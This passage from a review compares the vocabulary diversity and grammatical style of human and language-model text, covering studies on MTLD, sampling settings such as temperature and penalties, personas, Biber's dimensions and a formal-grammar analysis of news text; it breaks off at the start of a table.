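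Thirty essays from one model are more like 30 attempts by one writer than essays by 30 people. The standard deviation of MATTR was 0.6 to 0.8 within each model and 1.6 to 2.1 within each human group. This uniformity makes the models easier to recognise. The program learned from essays by the same four models it was tested on, so its accuracy of 97.2% may not carry over to models from other companies. An early conference abstract from the project, *Lexical diversity in human- and LLM-generated text*, also covered the chatbots Claude and Bard, and reported a preliminary result that texts by models varied less than texts by people.

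The journal version, *Do Large Language Models Produce Texts With "Human-Like" Lexical Diversity?* (2026), accepted by the *International Journal of Applied Linguistics*, makes a narrower claim than the original paper. It adds "Evidence From Four ChatGPT Models" to the title and limits the conclusion to responses to this one essay question.

### Within single texts, newer models score higher

Whether people or models use the more varied vocabulary can depend on the model. In *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*, Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) took essays on 90 topics that high-school students had posted on an online forum and asked two versions of ChatGPT to write about the same topics. The students averaged 95.7 on MTLD, compared with 75.7 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 108.9 for ChatGPT-4. The topics, prompt and measure were the same for both versions,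 so changing the model was enough to reverse the result. The models also wrote less than the students, about 250 words against 339, which is further evidence that longer texts do not explain the high scores of newer models.

Current models score even higher. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) gave 18 models from 11 developers 112 writing tasks, divided into emails, essays, social media posts and workplace chat. They calculated MTLD for 120 outputs per model in each category and compared the averages with those of human texts written before ChatGPT. Every model's average was higher than the human average in all four categories.

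The human texts in *SlopBench* came from existing collections, such as tweets and the emails of employees at the energy company Enron, and not from people doing the same tasks as the models. Many tweets and chat messages are too short for a reliable MTLD score, so email is the best comparison. The Enron emails have a median length of 90 words, and the median upper limit on length in the email tasks was 110 words.

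A third study, *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, measured the MTLD of news text by people and older models, and found that people scored higher than every model. The table compares the results of all three studies.

| Source | Texts | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns* | News articles | 96.5 | Falcon 57.4; Mistral 86.3; four sizes of LLaMA 89.8 to 94.6 |
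| Herbold and colleagues | Student essays | 95.7 | ChatGPT-3.5 75.7; ChatGPT-4 108.9 |
| Roongta and colleagues | Emails | 101.5 | 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5) |

The human averages are within six points of one another, while the model averages range from 57 to 150. The news study reduced words to their dictionary forms first, which lowers scores, so small differences between rows mean little. But the overall rise fits the essay experiment, in which ChatGPT-4.5 and o4 mini had higher MATTR scores than the two older models. *SlopBench*, the other source of evidence on newer models, lacks the experiment's matched human answers, but it also doesn't rely on paid participants, who may have hurried.

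Some results do not fit this account. ChatGPT-3.5's vocabulary was less diverse than people's in the study by Herbold and colleagues but more diverse in the one by Kendro and colleagues. Differences between the human writers may explain this. Herbold and colleagues believe the students had revised their essays at least once with help from native speakers, whereas the Prolific participants had less reason to polish theirs. The two teams also used different measures, and OpenAI may have updated the model between the two studies. Another exception comes from news text, where *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found lower lexical diversity in newer, instruction-tuned models than in an older generation.

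A high MTLD score is at most a weak sign of good vocabulary. In a study by Herbold and colleagues, 111 teachers rated the essays without knowing who had written them. Their ratings for vocabulary had a correlation of only 0.12 with MTLD.

### Across many texts, models repeat themselves

In the same collection, the final part of every ChatGPT essay began with "In conclusion". The phrase hardly affects the MTLD of any one essay because it occurs only once in each.

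Roongta and colleagues measured this kind of repetition by giving each model the same task up to ten times and comparing the first five words of its answers. For Mistral Large, the most common opening accounted on average for about 92% of the answers to a task. Even for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the least repetitive model, it accounted for about a third. Removing greetings such as "Hi Carol" lowered these figures only slightly. There is no human figure for repeated openings because people were not asked to repeat a task. On lexical diversity, Mistral Large was still in the middle of the group and above the human average in all four categories.

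Studies that pool many texts generally find a smaller vocabulary in model output. In *Playing with words*, Reviriego, Conde and colleagues (2023) combined the answers to each type of question and found fewer distinct words in ChatGPT-3.5's answers than in people's. They described their results as very preliminary. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) compared one human and one ChatGPT answer to each question in a large set in English and Chinese. People gave shorter answers but used a larger vocabulary overall. On medical questions, ChatGPT's answers were nearly twice as long on average, yet they contained fewer distinct words in total. Longer texts should contain more distinct words, so length can't explain this result. This makes the evidence unusually clear, but it applies to a version of ChatGPT from around its launch.

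*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* repeated the comparison with 12 models released around 2024, using questions that people had already answered. The models' answers shared more word sequences with one another than the human answers did. On a scale where 100 means no overlap, people scored 89 and models 80, and larger models scored no higher than smaller ones. Vocabulary also grew more slowly in model text, but part of this difference could come from the human text covering a wider range of topics. Human answers averaged 79 words and model answers 243, so 10,000 words of text cover about 127 questions when written by people and only about 41 when written by models.

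The largest of these comparisons, Massaro's *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), used two collections of eight million words each, one written by people and one by various models. The human collection has 122,758 distinct words and the model collection 46,260. Four-word sequences also repeat more in the model texts, where 69% are distinct, compared with 89% in the human texts. For example, "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the model collection and 870 times in the human one.

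Massaro chose the human texts at random from a larger collection, so they do not answer the prompts that the models received. If the human texts cover more subjects, they will contain more names and technical terms. Misspellings also count as new words, and people probably make more of them. Massaro partly tested for this by repeating the analysis without any word or phrase that occurs only once. The gap between people and models, measured by the slope of the Zipf line, then shrinks by about half for single words and by more than a third for four-word sequences. Rare items therefore explain a good part of the difference, but the models still rely on a stock of common phrases.

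Massaro concludes from the smaller number of phrases that people are likely to express more ideas than models in the same number of words. This assumes that different wording means different content, which Massaro calls a coarse assumption. *emb-diversity* (2026) provides evidence against it. The paper compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by models on the same topics, using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. The average distance between two essays was 0.35 for people and 0.09 for models with an embedding of style, but 0.825 and 0.824 with an embedding of meaning. The shared topics may have made the meanings similar in both groups, but the result still shows that model texts can be far more uniform in style than human texts without being noticeably more uniform in content.

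### The effect of the task

The diversity benchmark by Guo and colleagues shows that the choice of measure does not settle the dispute, because models are not always more diverse within texts and less diverse across them. They took 10,000 items for each of five tasks, generated answers with six models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and compared these with the human originals. The table gives their lexical score, which is the average percentage of distinct words and short word sequences in the whole set of answers.

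| Task | People | Range of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a Wikipedia passage | 67.1 | 55.5 to 63.1 |
| Translating French news into English | 61.2 | 57.2 to 59.4 |
| Summarising BBC news articles | 59.0 | 61.8 to 65.6 |
| Writing the next line of a dialogue | 40.3 | 40.7 to 50.5 |
| Continuing a story | 59.0 | 52.3 to 56.9 |

On the same measure, all six models used a more diverse vocabulary than people in summaries and dialogue, and a less diverse one in the other three tasks. The human dialogues were written for learners of English and kept to everyday topics, while the models often moved on to more complex ones. The low human score in dialogue therefore reflects the purpose of the texts rather than the limits of the writers' vocabulary.

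Guo and colleagues rank story writing as the most creative of the five tasks and continuing Wikipedia passages as the least. They emphasise that models fall behind people in story writing, but people also scored higher than every model on the Wikipedia task, so creativity can't be the whole explanation. The models were fairly small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the benchmark is better evidence that scores depend on the task than of how current models would score.

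*Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (2025) reports an exception to the high scores of models within single texts. Its 68.9 million AI responses had a MATTR of 0.67 and an MTLD of 30.6, well below the values for blogs and Reddit posts. Differences between the tasks are a more likely cause than the program's treatment of all the responses as one continuous text. The blogs and Reddit posts were not answers to the same prompts, whereas roughly four-fifths of the MATTR windows fell within a single response, since the windows were 50 tokens long and the responses averaged 259. The MTLD is also less than half of what ChatGPT-3.5 scored on student essays, which suggests that the collection contains very different kinds of text or that its compilers counted words differently.

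The method distorts the figure for Twitter far more. Tweets in the same study averaged 21 tokens, so each window covered parts of several tweets, often by different people. Twitter's MATTR was 0.88, the highest of all the sources.

Evidence from languages other than English is limited and mixed. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* found that human answers used a larger vocabulary than ChatGPT's in Chinese, as in English. A comparison involving learners of German found richer vocabulary in ChatGPT's texts.

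*A stylometric machine learning framework for authorship attribution*, published in 2026, compared 30 short-story adaptations written by non-native students of German with 30 written by ChatGPT. The average TTR was 0.58 for the students and 0.74 for ChatGPT, whose texts were slightly longer. Since TTR tends to fall as texts get longer, length does not explain ChatGPT's higher average, but language learners are easy to outdo in vocabulary.

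### One model compared with many people

A large collection of human text usually has hundreds or thousands of authors with different habits and interests, whereas the model text often comes from a single system. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) shows how much this difference affects comparisons of vocabulary. In samples of equal size, human news writers used about twice as many different dictionary entries as any one model. But a sample drawn from the combined output of all the models was more diverse than the human one, because each model had a narrow vocabulary that differed from the others'. Combining models does not always close the gap, however. Massaro's collection also combined several models and still had far fewer distinct words than the human collection.

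Comparisons of one model with one person are rare. Massaro compared *The Inner Life of an AI*, a memoir that ChatGPT generated from a human editor's prompts in 2022, with the opening of *The Education of Henry Adams*, the memoir of an American historian. In samples of about 31,000 words each, Adams used 4,666 distinct words and ChatGPT used 2,316. The phrase "as an AI" occurs 110 times in ChatGPT's book, while the most frequent three-word sequence in the Adams excerpt, "he could not", occurs 22 times. A celebrated author and an early chatbot are not typical of people and models today.

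A better test would ask the same people to answer many questions, put those questions to current models, cut all answers to equal length, and measure diversity both within and across the answers. None of these studies did this, so it is unclear whether a current model repeats itself more from one text to the next than an individual person does. But the comparison with many people is the relevant one for the fear that words will fall out of use, because if thousands of writers have the same model write for them, its vocabulary replaces their combined vocabulary.

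## Changing the model version, settings and assigned role

Most comparisons with human writers test a model with one combination of settings and no assigned role. In an experiment called "Cave Verba" (Latin for "beware of words"), Martínez and colleagues examined how much the settings and role affect the diversity of ChatGPT's vocabulary. They knew of no earlier study that had done so.

Martínez and colleagues used 501 prompts: 126 TOEFL essay topics, 175 writing prompts from the *New York Times* (57 argumentative and 118 narrative), and 200 questions on medicine, finance, computing and other subjects. They left out summaries and translations because they wanted the model to write new text. GPT-3.5 answered every prompt, while GPT-4 answered only those from the *New York Times*. They varied four settings and assigned eleven roles, then measured diversity with root TTR, Maas, MATTR and MTLD.

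GPT-4 usually used a more diverse vocabulary than GPT-3.5 at the same settings. Vocabulary was generally more diverse in essays than in answers to questions. The table gives the results for the four settings.

| Setting | Values tested | Values with valid text | Effect on diversity within that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.2 | Slight rise |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 | All | Almost none, with a small rise near 1 |
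| Frequency penalty | −2 to 2 | 0 and 0.5 | Slightly higher at 0.5 |
| Presence penalty | −2 to 2 | All | Roughly linear rise |

### How the settings change the next word

All four settings change the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the program picks one. In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook example, the candidates were "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08).

Raising the temperature narrows the differences between these probabilities. "All" is 30 times as likely as "that" at a temperature of 0.5, about 5.5 times as likely at 1 and 2.3 times as likely at 2. At a temperature of 2, the four words have probabilities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15.

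Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With p at 0.9, the program discards "that" and rescales the other three to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. With p at 0.7, only "all" and "the" remain. Setting p to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The two penalties lower the raw scores of tokens that the text already contains:

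u′(w) = u(w) − F × c(w) − P × s(w)

Here u(w) is the token's original score, c(w) is the number of times it has occurred so far, and s(w) is 1 if it has occurred and 0 if not. F is the frequency penalty and P the presence penalty. If "all" has already occurred three times, a presence penalty of 0.5 lowers its probability from 0.44 to 0.32, while a frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.15. Negative penalties encourage repetition.

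This difference probably explains why the presence penalty never broke the text and the frequency penalty did. Even at its maximum of 2, the presence penalty only divides a token's odds by about seven, however often the token has occurred. The frequency penalty grows each time the token occurs. In an essay where "the" has occurred 20 times, a frequency penalty of 1 divides its odds by almost 500 million, and the model can hardly write a normal English sentence without that word.

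The presence penalty had the clearest effect, which is unsurprising because it discourages repeated tokens and diversity measures depend on how often words repeat. The higher scores therefore confirm that the setting works as intended, but they don't show that the model's word choice improved.

### Why broken text scores as highly diverse

At temperatures of 1.4 and above, many of the words in ChatGPT's answers were not real words. One such answer contains the sequence "undertaking lengthy fulfilievedg bent structure ballo". The researchers excluded these settings from their analysis.

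A calculation shows how text can break down so suddenly. Suppose one suitable token has a probability of 99%, and 100,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 1% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 increases the chance of an unsuitable token from 1% to 13%, and at 1.4 it is 50%. Each mistake then becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token.

This kind of failure raises diversity scores, because every invented string counts as a new word type and words chosen nearly at random seldom repeat. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) measured the effect in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, prompts corresponding to 2,000 English texts written by people, and generated answers with 37 configurations. The table also includes perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model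 to predict.

| Text | MTLD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.6 | 14.3 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28.2 | 2.6 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 70.2 | 11.1 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 121.4 | 38.1 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 684.8 | 612.5 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 7,081 | 7,049 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 15,265 | 14,476 |

MTLD is meant to be the average length of a stretch with varied vocabulary, called a factor, but a value of 15,265 far exceeds the texts' average length of 443 model tokens. This can happen when a text has too little repetition to complete even one factor. If 396 of 400 words are distinct, the text completes only 0.036 of a factor, and dividing 400 by that fraction gives an MTLD of 11,200.

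Broken text does not always score high. With a negative frequency penalty, ChatGPT repeated letters and words, and its scores fell. Even when a text makes sense, a score close to the human average is weak evidence of a human-like vocabulary. The MTLD of Llama-3.2-3B passes the human average between temperatures of 0.9 and 1.0, so a researcher could match that average by adjusting the temperature alone.

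### Why some models respond less to temperature

The settings affected Llama-3.2-3B much more than ChatGPT. Raising top-p from 0.3 to 0.95 increased Llama's MTLD from 24.0 to 83.7, whereas top-p made almost no difference to ChatGPT. One possible reason is that ChatGPT is instruction-tuned, while Llama-3.2-3B, going by Meta's naming, is a base model. If training has concentrated nearly all the probability on one token, moderate changes to temperature or top-p rarely change which token is chosen.

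*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) tested three models on a word-association task, in which they respond to a cue word with another word. Responses generally varied more at higher temperatures but also became less typical of human ones. Qwen, the largest model, gave almost the same responses even at a temperature of 2, because its first choice scored far above the alternatives.

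Studies of longer texts also find modest effects at ordinary temperatures. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-4.5, the first 500 words of English and Czech texts to continue. They measured diversity using MATTR with a window of 100 words. Diversity was at least as high at a temperature of 1 as at 0 in every comparison except for DeepSeek in Czech. Several Anthropic models were close to the human texts at both temperatures.

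Part of the increase may come from less repetition. At a temperature of 0, models occasionally repeated a sentence or paragraph over and over, which lowers MATTR if the repetition falls within the window. At a temperature of 1, they tended to drift from the topic or style of the prompt, and new topics introduce new words. A related study, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), found no systematic effect of temperature on broader features of style in either language.

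In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026), the TTR of a model's answers also changed little between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. The answers were almost the same length at every temperature, about 151 tokens, so differences in length did not hide an effect. Giving the model retrieved documents had a larger effect than temperature and lowered the TTR, but those answers were also longer, which lowers the ratio by itself.

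Changing the temperature doesn't remove the difference between model and human vocabulary either. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) generated texts from 1,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Lexical diversity was the most useful of 14 features for telling these texts from human ones at every temperature, although accuracy fell modestly as the temperature rose.

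The variety of ideas may be even harder to increase by raising the temperature. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 990 model-generated ideas at each temperature and sorted them into categories. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories from 22 to 23 and combinations of categories from 89 to 97. At 2.0, the text was often too garbled to sort.

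### Settings that companies have removed

Developers change these settings through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to a model. Several companies no longer let developers change these settings for their newer models.

Anthropic removed the temperature and top-p settings in steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, accepted either setting, but not both in one request. Claude Opus 4.7, launched on 16 April 2026 according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, accepts neither. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that any value other than the default produces an error on this and later Opus models, and on Claude Sonnet 5. The company recommends using the prompt to guide the model instead. It also warns that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models, so researchers who used that setting can't assume their results are exactly repeatable.

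Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, fixes temperature, top-p and the presence penalty on Kimi K2.6. Developers could change the presence penalty, the setting with the clearest effect in Cave Verba, on earlier K2 models, but it is always 0 on K2.6.

OpenAI's models differ in which settings they support. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* still defines all four settings but warns that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may not support them. A user-made table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, indicates that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. An exception is GPT-5.2, which accepts temperature and top-p when the developer turns reasoning off. For the newer GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Model guidance* describes controls for reasoning effort and length, and advises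 developers to set the tone in the prompt. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that the flagship version, gpt-5.6-sol, has no temperature setting.

Researchers can't repeat Cave Verba on its original models either. OpenAI announced that it would shut down the GPT-3.5 version on 28 September 2026 and the GPT-4 version on 23 October 2026. Researchers can still vary the settings of models they can download and run themselves, but for many commercial models the prompt is now the main way to influence vocabulary.

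### Roles and personas

Cave Verba also tested prompts that told ChatGPT what kind of person to answer as. One of the eleven conditions had no assigned role. The other ten assigned the role of a five-year-old child, an erudite person with a rich vocabulary, or a male or female version of a young adult, an elderly adult, an affluent adult or a lower-class adult. Martínez and colleagues chose these roles because research on human speakers has linked vocabulary to age and social class, though findings on gender are more mixed.

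The child role lowered diversity on all four measures. The erudite role raised diversity on root TTR and Maas, which are calculated over all the answers in a category together, but hardly raised it on MATTR and MTLD, which are calculated for each answer separately. For example, replacing "use" with "employ" in one answer and "utilise" in another adds two distinct words to the collection but doesn't necessarily change the number of distinct words in either answer.

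The adult roles differed little by age, sex or class. Martínez and colleagues conclude that there seems to be no reason to worry about gender bias in the lexical diversity of ChatGPT's answers. This conclusion is narrow because diversity scores don't reflect which words a text contains. If the model described women in terms of their families and men in terms of their careers, both sets of answers could have the same score.

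The role effects may not hold for other models. When Martínez and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment with two smaller models, Llama 3 8B also had lower diversity in the child role, and its diversity varied less in the other roles. Mistral-7B's diversity did not change significantly in any role, including the child. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have learned the child style from collections of simple explanations such as "Explain Like I'm Five", but they could not check this because OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data.

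Developers who generate training data with a model sometimes assign it thousands of personas, hoping the answers will vary as they would between people. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested this in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, using 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas. They compared detailed descriptions, such as a public relations manager with knowledge of press releases for influencers, with short versions that gave only the job. They calculated each score from 100 answers, one per prompt, each written with a different persona.

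One of their five diversity measures was the compression ratio, which is lower when a collection repeats itself less. They also ran a version in which the prompt limited each answer to about the length of the human one. Under this limit, the results were:

| Writer | No persona | Short persona | Detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.29 | 2.24 | 2.20 |

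The human answers had a ratio of 2.51, so DeepSeek-V3 was less repetitive than people on this measure even without a persona, and Llama matched them when given one. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas increase lexical diversity, mainly in larger models, but that detailed personas do not increase it noticeably more than short ones.

The benefit is less clear for Llama than for DeepSeek-V3. With detailed personas and the length limit, Llama repeated long phrases across answers more often (its repetition score rose from 0.52 to 0.68), while DeepSeek-V3 repeated them slightly less (0.11 to 0.09). Personas may therefore make some parts of the answers more varied while leaving or adding stock phrases in others.

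For Llama, limiting the length of the output changed the compression ratio more than adding a persona did. Without a persona, the limit lowered the ratio from 2.77 to 2.57, whereas a detailed persona without the limit lowered it only to 2.71. Kambhatla and colleagues attribute the limit's effect to the model repeating itself less, but shorter texts tend to have lower compression ratios anyway, so part of the drop may come from the shorter length alone.

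## Counting grammatical and stylistic features

Vocabulary scores do not measure grammar. A writer can avoid repeating words and still build every sentence the same way. Many researchers compare how people and models construct sentences using Douglas Biber's method for describing how speech and writing vary. Others use a computer grammar that linguists wrote by hand.

### Biber's features and dimensions

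In the first step of Biber's method, a program labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical role, then counts the 67 features on Biber's list, such as contractions, past-tense verbs, passives and nominalisations. A nominalisation is a noun formed from a verb or an adjective, such as "development" from "develop". Researchers convert the counts to rates, usually per 1,000 words, to compare texts of different lengths.

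The next step is to find out which features vary together. Biber applied factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups features whose rates rise and fall together, to texts from 23 registers. Texts with many contractions, for example, also tend to have many present-tense verbs and few nouns. Biber named each group, or dimension, after what its features usually do in a text. Every feature has a loading between −1 and 1, which shows how closely it follows the dimension. The table gives some of the loadings from the appendix of *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*

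| Dimension | Contrast | Typical features and their loadings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved against informational | Contractions 0.90; nouns −0.80; prepositions −0.54 |
| 2 | Narrative against non-narrative | Past-tense verbs 0.90; third-person pronouns 0.73 |
| 3 | Explicit against situation-dependent reference | Nominalisations 0.36; time adverbials −0.60 |
| 4 | Open persuasion against neutral exposition | Infinitives 0.76; prediction modals such as "will" 0.54 |
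| 5 | Abstract against non-abstract | Passives without a named agent 0.43 |
| 6 | Elaboration while speaking against integrated information | Demonstratives 0.55 |

A researcher scores a text on a dimension by expressing each feature's rate in standard deviations above or below the average, then adding the values for features with positive loadings and subtracting those for features with negative loadings. A chat between friends would score high on dimension 1 and an encyclopedia article would score low.

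Biber's list also includes the type-token ratio, which has a loading of −0.54 on dimension 1. Informational texts therefore tend to have a more varied vocabulary. An informational style may explain part of the high lexical diversity of newer models' text.

### One sentence, counted

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) quotes a sentence that GPT-4o wrote about two fighters: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The same events could be described as "Bryan relies on his speed. He dances around the ring, and Show's heavy blows miss him." The table compares the two versions.

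| Feature | GPT-4o's version | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 13 | 16 |
| Present participial clauses | 2 | 0 |
| Nominalisations | 1 ("agility") | 0 |
| Present-tense verbs | 1 | 3 |
| Third-person pronouns | 1 | 3 |
| Clauses joined by "and" | 0 | 1 |

GPT-4o's version has only one full verb, "dances". The other two actions are in present participial clauses, which begin with an "-ing" form and have no subject or tense of their own. The plainer version scores as more involved on dimension 1, because present-tense verbs and joined clauses both raise the score.

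The differences partly cancel out on dimension 2, because participial clauses and third-person pronouns both count as narrative, and each version has more of one and fewer of the other. A model can therefore have a normal dimension score and still overuse a particular construction.

A single sentence is far too short to give a reliable rate. For example, a 13-word sentence with two participial clauses would have a rate of 154 per 1,000 words. According to *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, scores become stable in texts of about 400 words or more.

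### Base and instruction-tuned models

In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Reinhart and colleagues took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts in six genres: academic articles, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave each of six models the first passage and asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared the result with the second passage. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of two sizes of Llama 3.

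All four instruction-tuned models wrote in a dense, noun-heavy style. They used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalisations at about 1.5 to 2 times. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference in standard deviations.

| Feature | Example | Rate relative to people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "evading Show's heavy blows" | 5.3 | 1.38 |
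| "That" clause as subject | "That she left surprised him" | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalisation | "robustness" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | "bread and butter" | 1.9 | 0.81 |

Nominalisations have a larger effect size than "that" clauses as subject, even though their ratio is lower. This is probably because nearly every text contains nominalisations, while many contain no such clauses.

The Llama base models stayed much closer to the human rates than their instruction-tuned versions did. Both versions of each model share the same pretraining, so the pretraining texts can't explain a style that appears only after tuning. Reinhart and colleagues could not tell which part of the tuning was responsible, because the companies do not publish the details. Larger models were no closer to the human rates than smaller ones.

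Instruction-tuned models differ in style. Both GPT-4o models joined clauses with "and" less often than people, while all the Llama models did so more often. The GPT-4o models also used words like "barely" and "nearly" more often, while the Llama models avoided them. GPT-4o used passives without a named agent ("mistakes were made") about half as often as people. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for the claim that models use more passives, which is not true of GPT-4o.

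Word choice followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The base models' most overused words were mostly accidents. Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

Reinhart and colleagues removed a text for all models if any model refused or gave a very short answer, which left 8,290 of the 12,000 texts. Colando and colleagues report that 1,227 of the 2,000 academic articles remained. Refusals are unlikely to be random, so violent or sexual passages may be missing more often than others. A second corpus, in which 9,615 of 12,000 texts remained, served as a check on the results.

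How much the mismatch matters depends on the purpose of the text. David West Brown, a co-author, told Johndrow in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* that medical notes only need to be accurate and don't have to be in the doctor's voice, but that style matters a great deal in a job application.

### Scaling differences by the variation in human texts

People do not keep exactly the same style throughout a text either. A novel may open with description and move on to dialogue. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček take this into account. They had 16 models continue English and Czech texts, as in their work on temperature, then scored the English continuations on Biber's six dimensions and the Czech ones on eight dimensions from a similar analysis of Czech.

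For each dimension they calculated

b = mean(human second part − model's continuation) / SE(human second part − human first part)

SE is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average. Suppose the human second parts average 2 points on dimension 1, the model's continuations average −1, and the standard error is 0.3. Then b is 3 / 0.3, or 10. The overall score is the square root of the sum of the squared b values for all dimensions. A score of zero would mean the model matched the human averages exactly.

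A larger corpus would produce a higher b for the same difference in style, because a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. With 400 texts, the standard error is a twentieth of the standard deviation, so a b of 20 would mean that the model differed from people by one standard deviation.

Most models made English texts more informational. They also shifted the texts along dimension 3, often very strongly, which Milička and colleagues interpret as a move towards explicit reference. Their table lists the dimension's two poles in the opposite order to Biber's loadings, so the size of the shift is more certain than its direction. The nominalisations that Reinhart and colleagues found would fit a move towards explicit reference.

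Dimension 2 hardly changed. This does not contradict the finding on participial clauses, since a lack of past-tense verbs or third-person pronouns could offset them.

The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to the human texts overall. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, did particularly well on dimension 3. The chat version of GPT-3.5, which was tuned further than the completion version, differed from it on the first two dimensions mainly in fiction, such as mystery and romance. News and academic texts changed little. The completion version had also been through preference training, so this comparison is not a clean test of a base model.

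The models did worse in Czech. The best Czech score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, while the worst English scores were barely above that. The Czech score combines eight dimensions instead of six, but if the shifts were equal on every dimension, the two extra dimensions would raise the score by only about 15%. Several models, including the Llama and davinci-002 base models, could not produce usable Czech, so the evidence that base models have an advantage comes only from English.

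### Results by register

A model given 500 words of a text can imitate them even if it hasn't learned what is normal for that kind of text. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues set a harder task, in which they described the situation, such as the speakers and topics of a conversation, and the model had to infer the appropriate style. They tested seven open-weight, instruction-tuned models, with 600 texts per register.

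They measured the difference between human and model texts with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions and not just averages:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are human texts, y and y′ are model texts, and k measures how similar two texts are on the 67 features, from 1 for identical texts down towards 0. If human and model texts follow the same distribution, a human text is as similar to a model text as to another human text, and the result is close to zero. Comparing two samples of human texts gave at most about 0.0025 in every register.

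Every model was further from the human texts than this in every register. Which model came closest varied:

| Register | Human texts | Closest models | Tendencies in model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcribed recordings | Qwen 3 | Less involved; more phrases like "in which" |
| Academic writing | Introductions to language-technology papers | Apertus 70B | More split infinitives and phrasal coordination |
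| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Apertus 70B | Less openly persuasive |
| Stories | Posts on a Reddit writing forum | Qwen 3 | Often more past participial clauses |
| News | BBC articles | Qwen 3 | Generally more "that" clauses as subjects |

Model size does not explain the ranking, since the Qwen models have only 8 and 32 billion parameters. With few exceptions, the models used longer words, more attributive adjectives, more nominalisations and more present participial clauses than people did. They therefore share part of the style that Reinhart and colleagues found in GPT-4o and Llama 3.

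The models' conversations were much further from the human baseline than their instructions were. Part of this gap may come from the task. Nieth and colleagues asked the models to write a conversation, and a person asked to do the same would probably write tidy dialogue, as in a play, without the false starts of recorded speech. Giving the models one to three real examples should have made the task clearer, but it usually helped only a little.

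The models also varied less from text to text than people did in four of the five registers, but they varied more in conversation.

### Analysing news with a formal grammar

Biber's list contains only the features he chose to count, whereas a full grammar also covers rare constructions. Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar (HPSG) is a theory of syntax precise enough for a computer to apply. Its largest implementation, the English Resource Grammar, has 298 syntactic constructions, 1,398 lexical types and 44,366 dictionary entries. It can analyse about 94% of well-edited English sentences, and its developers designed it to reject ungrammatical ones.

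A lexical type is a class of words with the same grammatical behaviour. The noun "law" belongs to one type in "the law changed" and to another in "a law that companies must publish their accounts", where a clause completes its meaning. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues found both uses in articles written by people, but only the first in text from LLaMA 65B.

*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* applies this grammar to opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* and to text from six models released before October 2023. Each model received the headline and the first three words. The paper measures variety with Shannon's H, where higher values mean more variety.

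| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
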